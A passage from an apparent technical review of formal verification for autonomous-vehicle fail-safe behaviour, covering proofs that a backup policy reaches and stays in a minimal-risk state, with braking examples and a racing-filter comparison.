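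### Why a safe stop needs a proof of arrival

After a serious fault, the car has to reach a minimal-risk condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. Zheng and colleagues require the backup policy to meet the safety constraint on the way, bring the car into the set M of minimal-risk states by some finite step K, and keep it there from then on.

Forward invariance doesn't guarantee this. A car with a failed camera could follow an empty motorway at 20 m/s without ever leaving its certified region or stopping. One way to prove arrival is to add a second function W, which is never negative and measures how far the car still is from M. At every certified state x whose next state is not yet in M, the verifier has to show that

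W(f_π(x)) ≤ W(x) − δ

for some fixed δ > 0. W can't fall forever without becoming negative, so the car reaches M after at most W(x)/δ + 1 steps. For the braking car, W can simply be the speed. Full braking reduces it by 0.8 m/s in each step of 0.1 s, so a car at 20 m/s stops after 25 steps.

Stopping on the hard shoulder is harder than stopping wherever the car happens to be. Suppose a fault leaves the steering with 10 s of backup power, and the car must travel 150 m to a free stopping place. If it holds 20 m/s for 125 m and then brakes, it stops after 8.75 s. If the stopping place is 200 m away, the same plan takes 11.25 s, so the steering loses power before the car stops. Both trips can satisfy the same collision certificate, so the state must include the remaining backup power for a proof to distinguish them.

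Vertovec and colleagues built a verifier that checks invariance, but they leave certificates for reaching a target to future work. Online methods have an advantage here because the backup or fail-safe trajectory they simulate includes reaching the target.

The opposite mistake is to prove that the car can reach a target state but not that it can stay there. *Winning a Won Game* shows the effect in a racing simulator, with 1,000 races for each of three filters. The first filter was designed to get ahead of an opponent without a collision, the second to do that and then stay safely ahead, and the third only to avoid collisions.

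| Aim of the filter | Safe races | Overtakes per race |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 98.2% | 1.0 |
| Get ahead safely | 56.8% | 3.6 |
| Get ahead and stay there safely | 98.0% | 9.6 |

The middle filter probably did badly because it only has to reach the target, even if a crash follows. A safe stop has the same problem if the car comes to rest where other traffic will hit it. Standstill alone isn't enough, so M must contain only places where the car can remain. Zheng and colleagues add that current designs rarely connect formal fail-safe concepts with regulatory definitions of a minimal-risk condition.

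### Whether the problem is still open

Zheng and colleagues write that certifying learned safety functions for contingencies "remains a significant open problem". Two works from October 2026 come close to contradicting this claim, from opposite sides.

Clement and colleagues prove their result and test on a physical vehicle. The proof assumes a single mode with a fixed corridor, so it does not cover the one contingency they tested, a newly detected obstacle.

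Sahin and colleagues include friction as an input and use a full-size car, but they don't provide a proof, and their function doesn't allow for a sudden change of grip. They describe formal verification as complementary to their work.

These results therefore do not refute the claim for cars that steer. The claim does not hold for every system, because the braking function at the start of this section is a small ReLU network with a proof that covers sudden ice. A convincing next step would be a lane-keeping certificate for two levels of grip. Zheng and colleagues' objection would be much weaker if a solver proved invariance at both levels and during the switch between them, and the certified region still allowed the car to drive at a useful speed.
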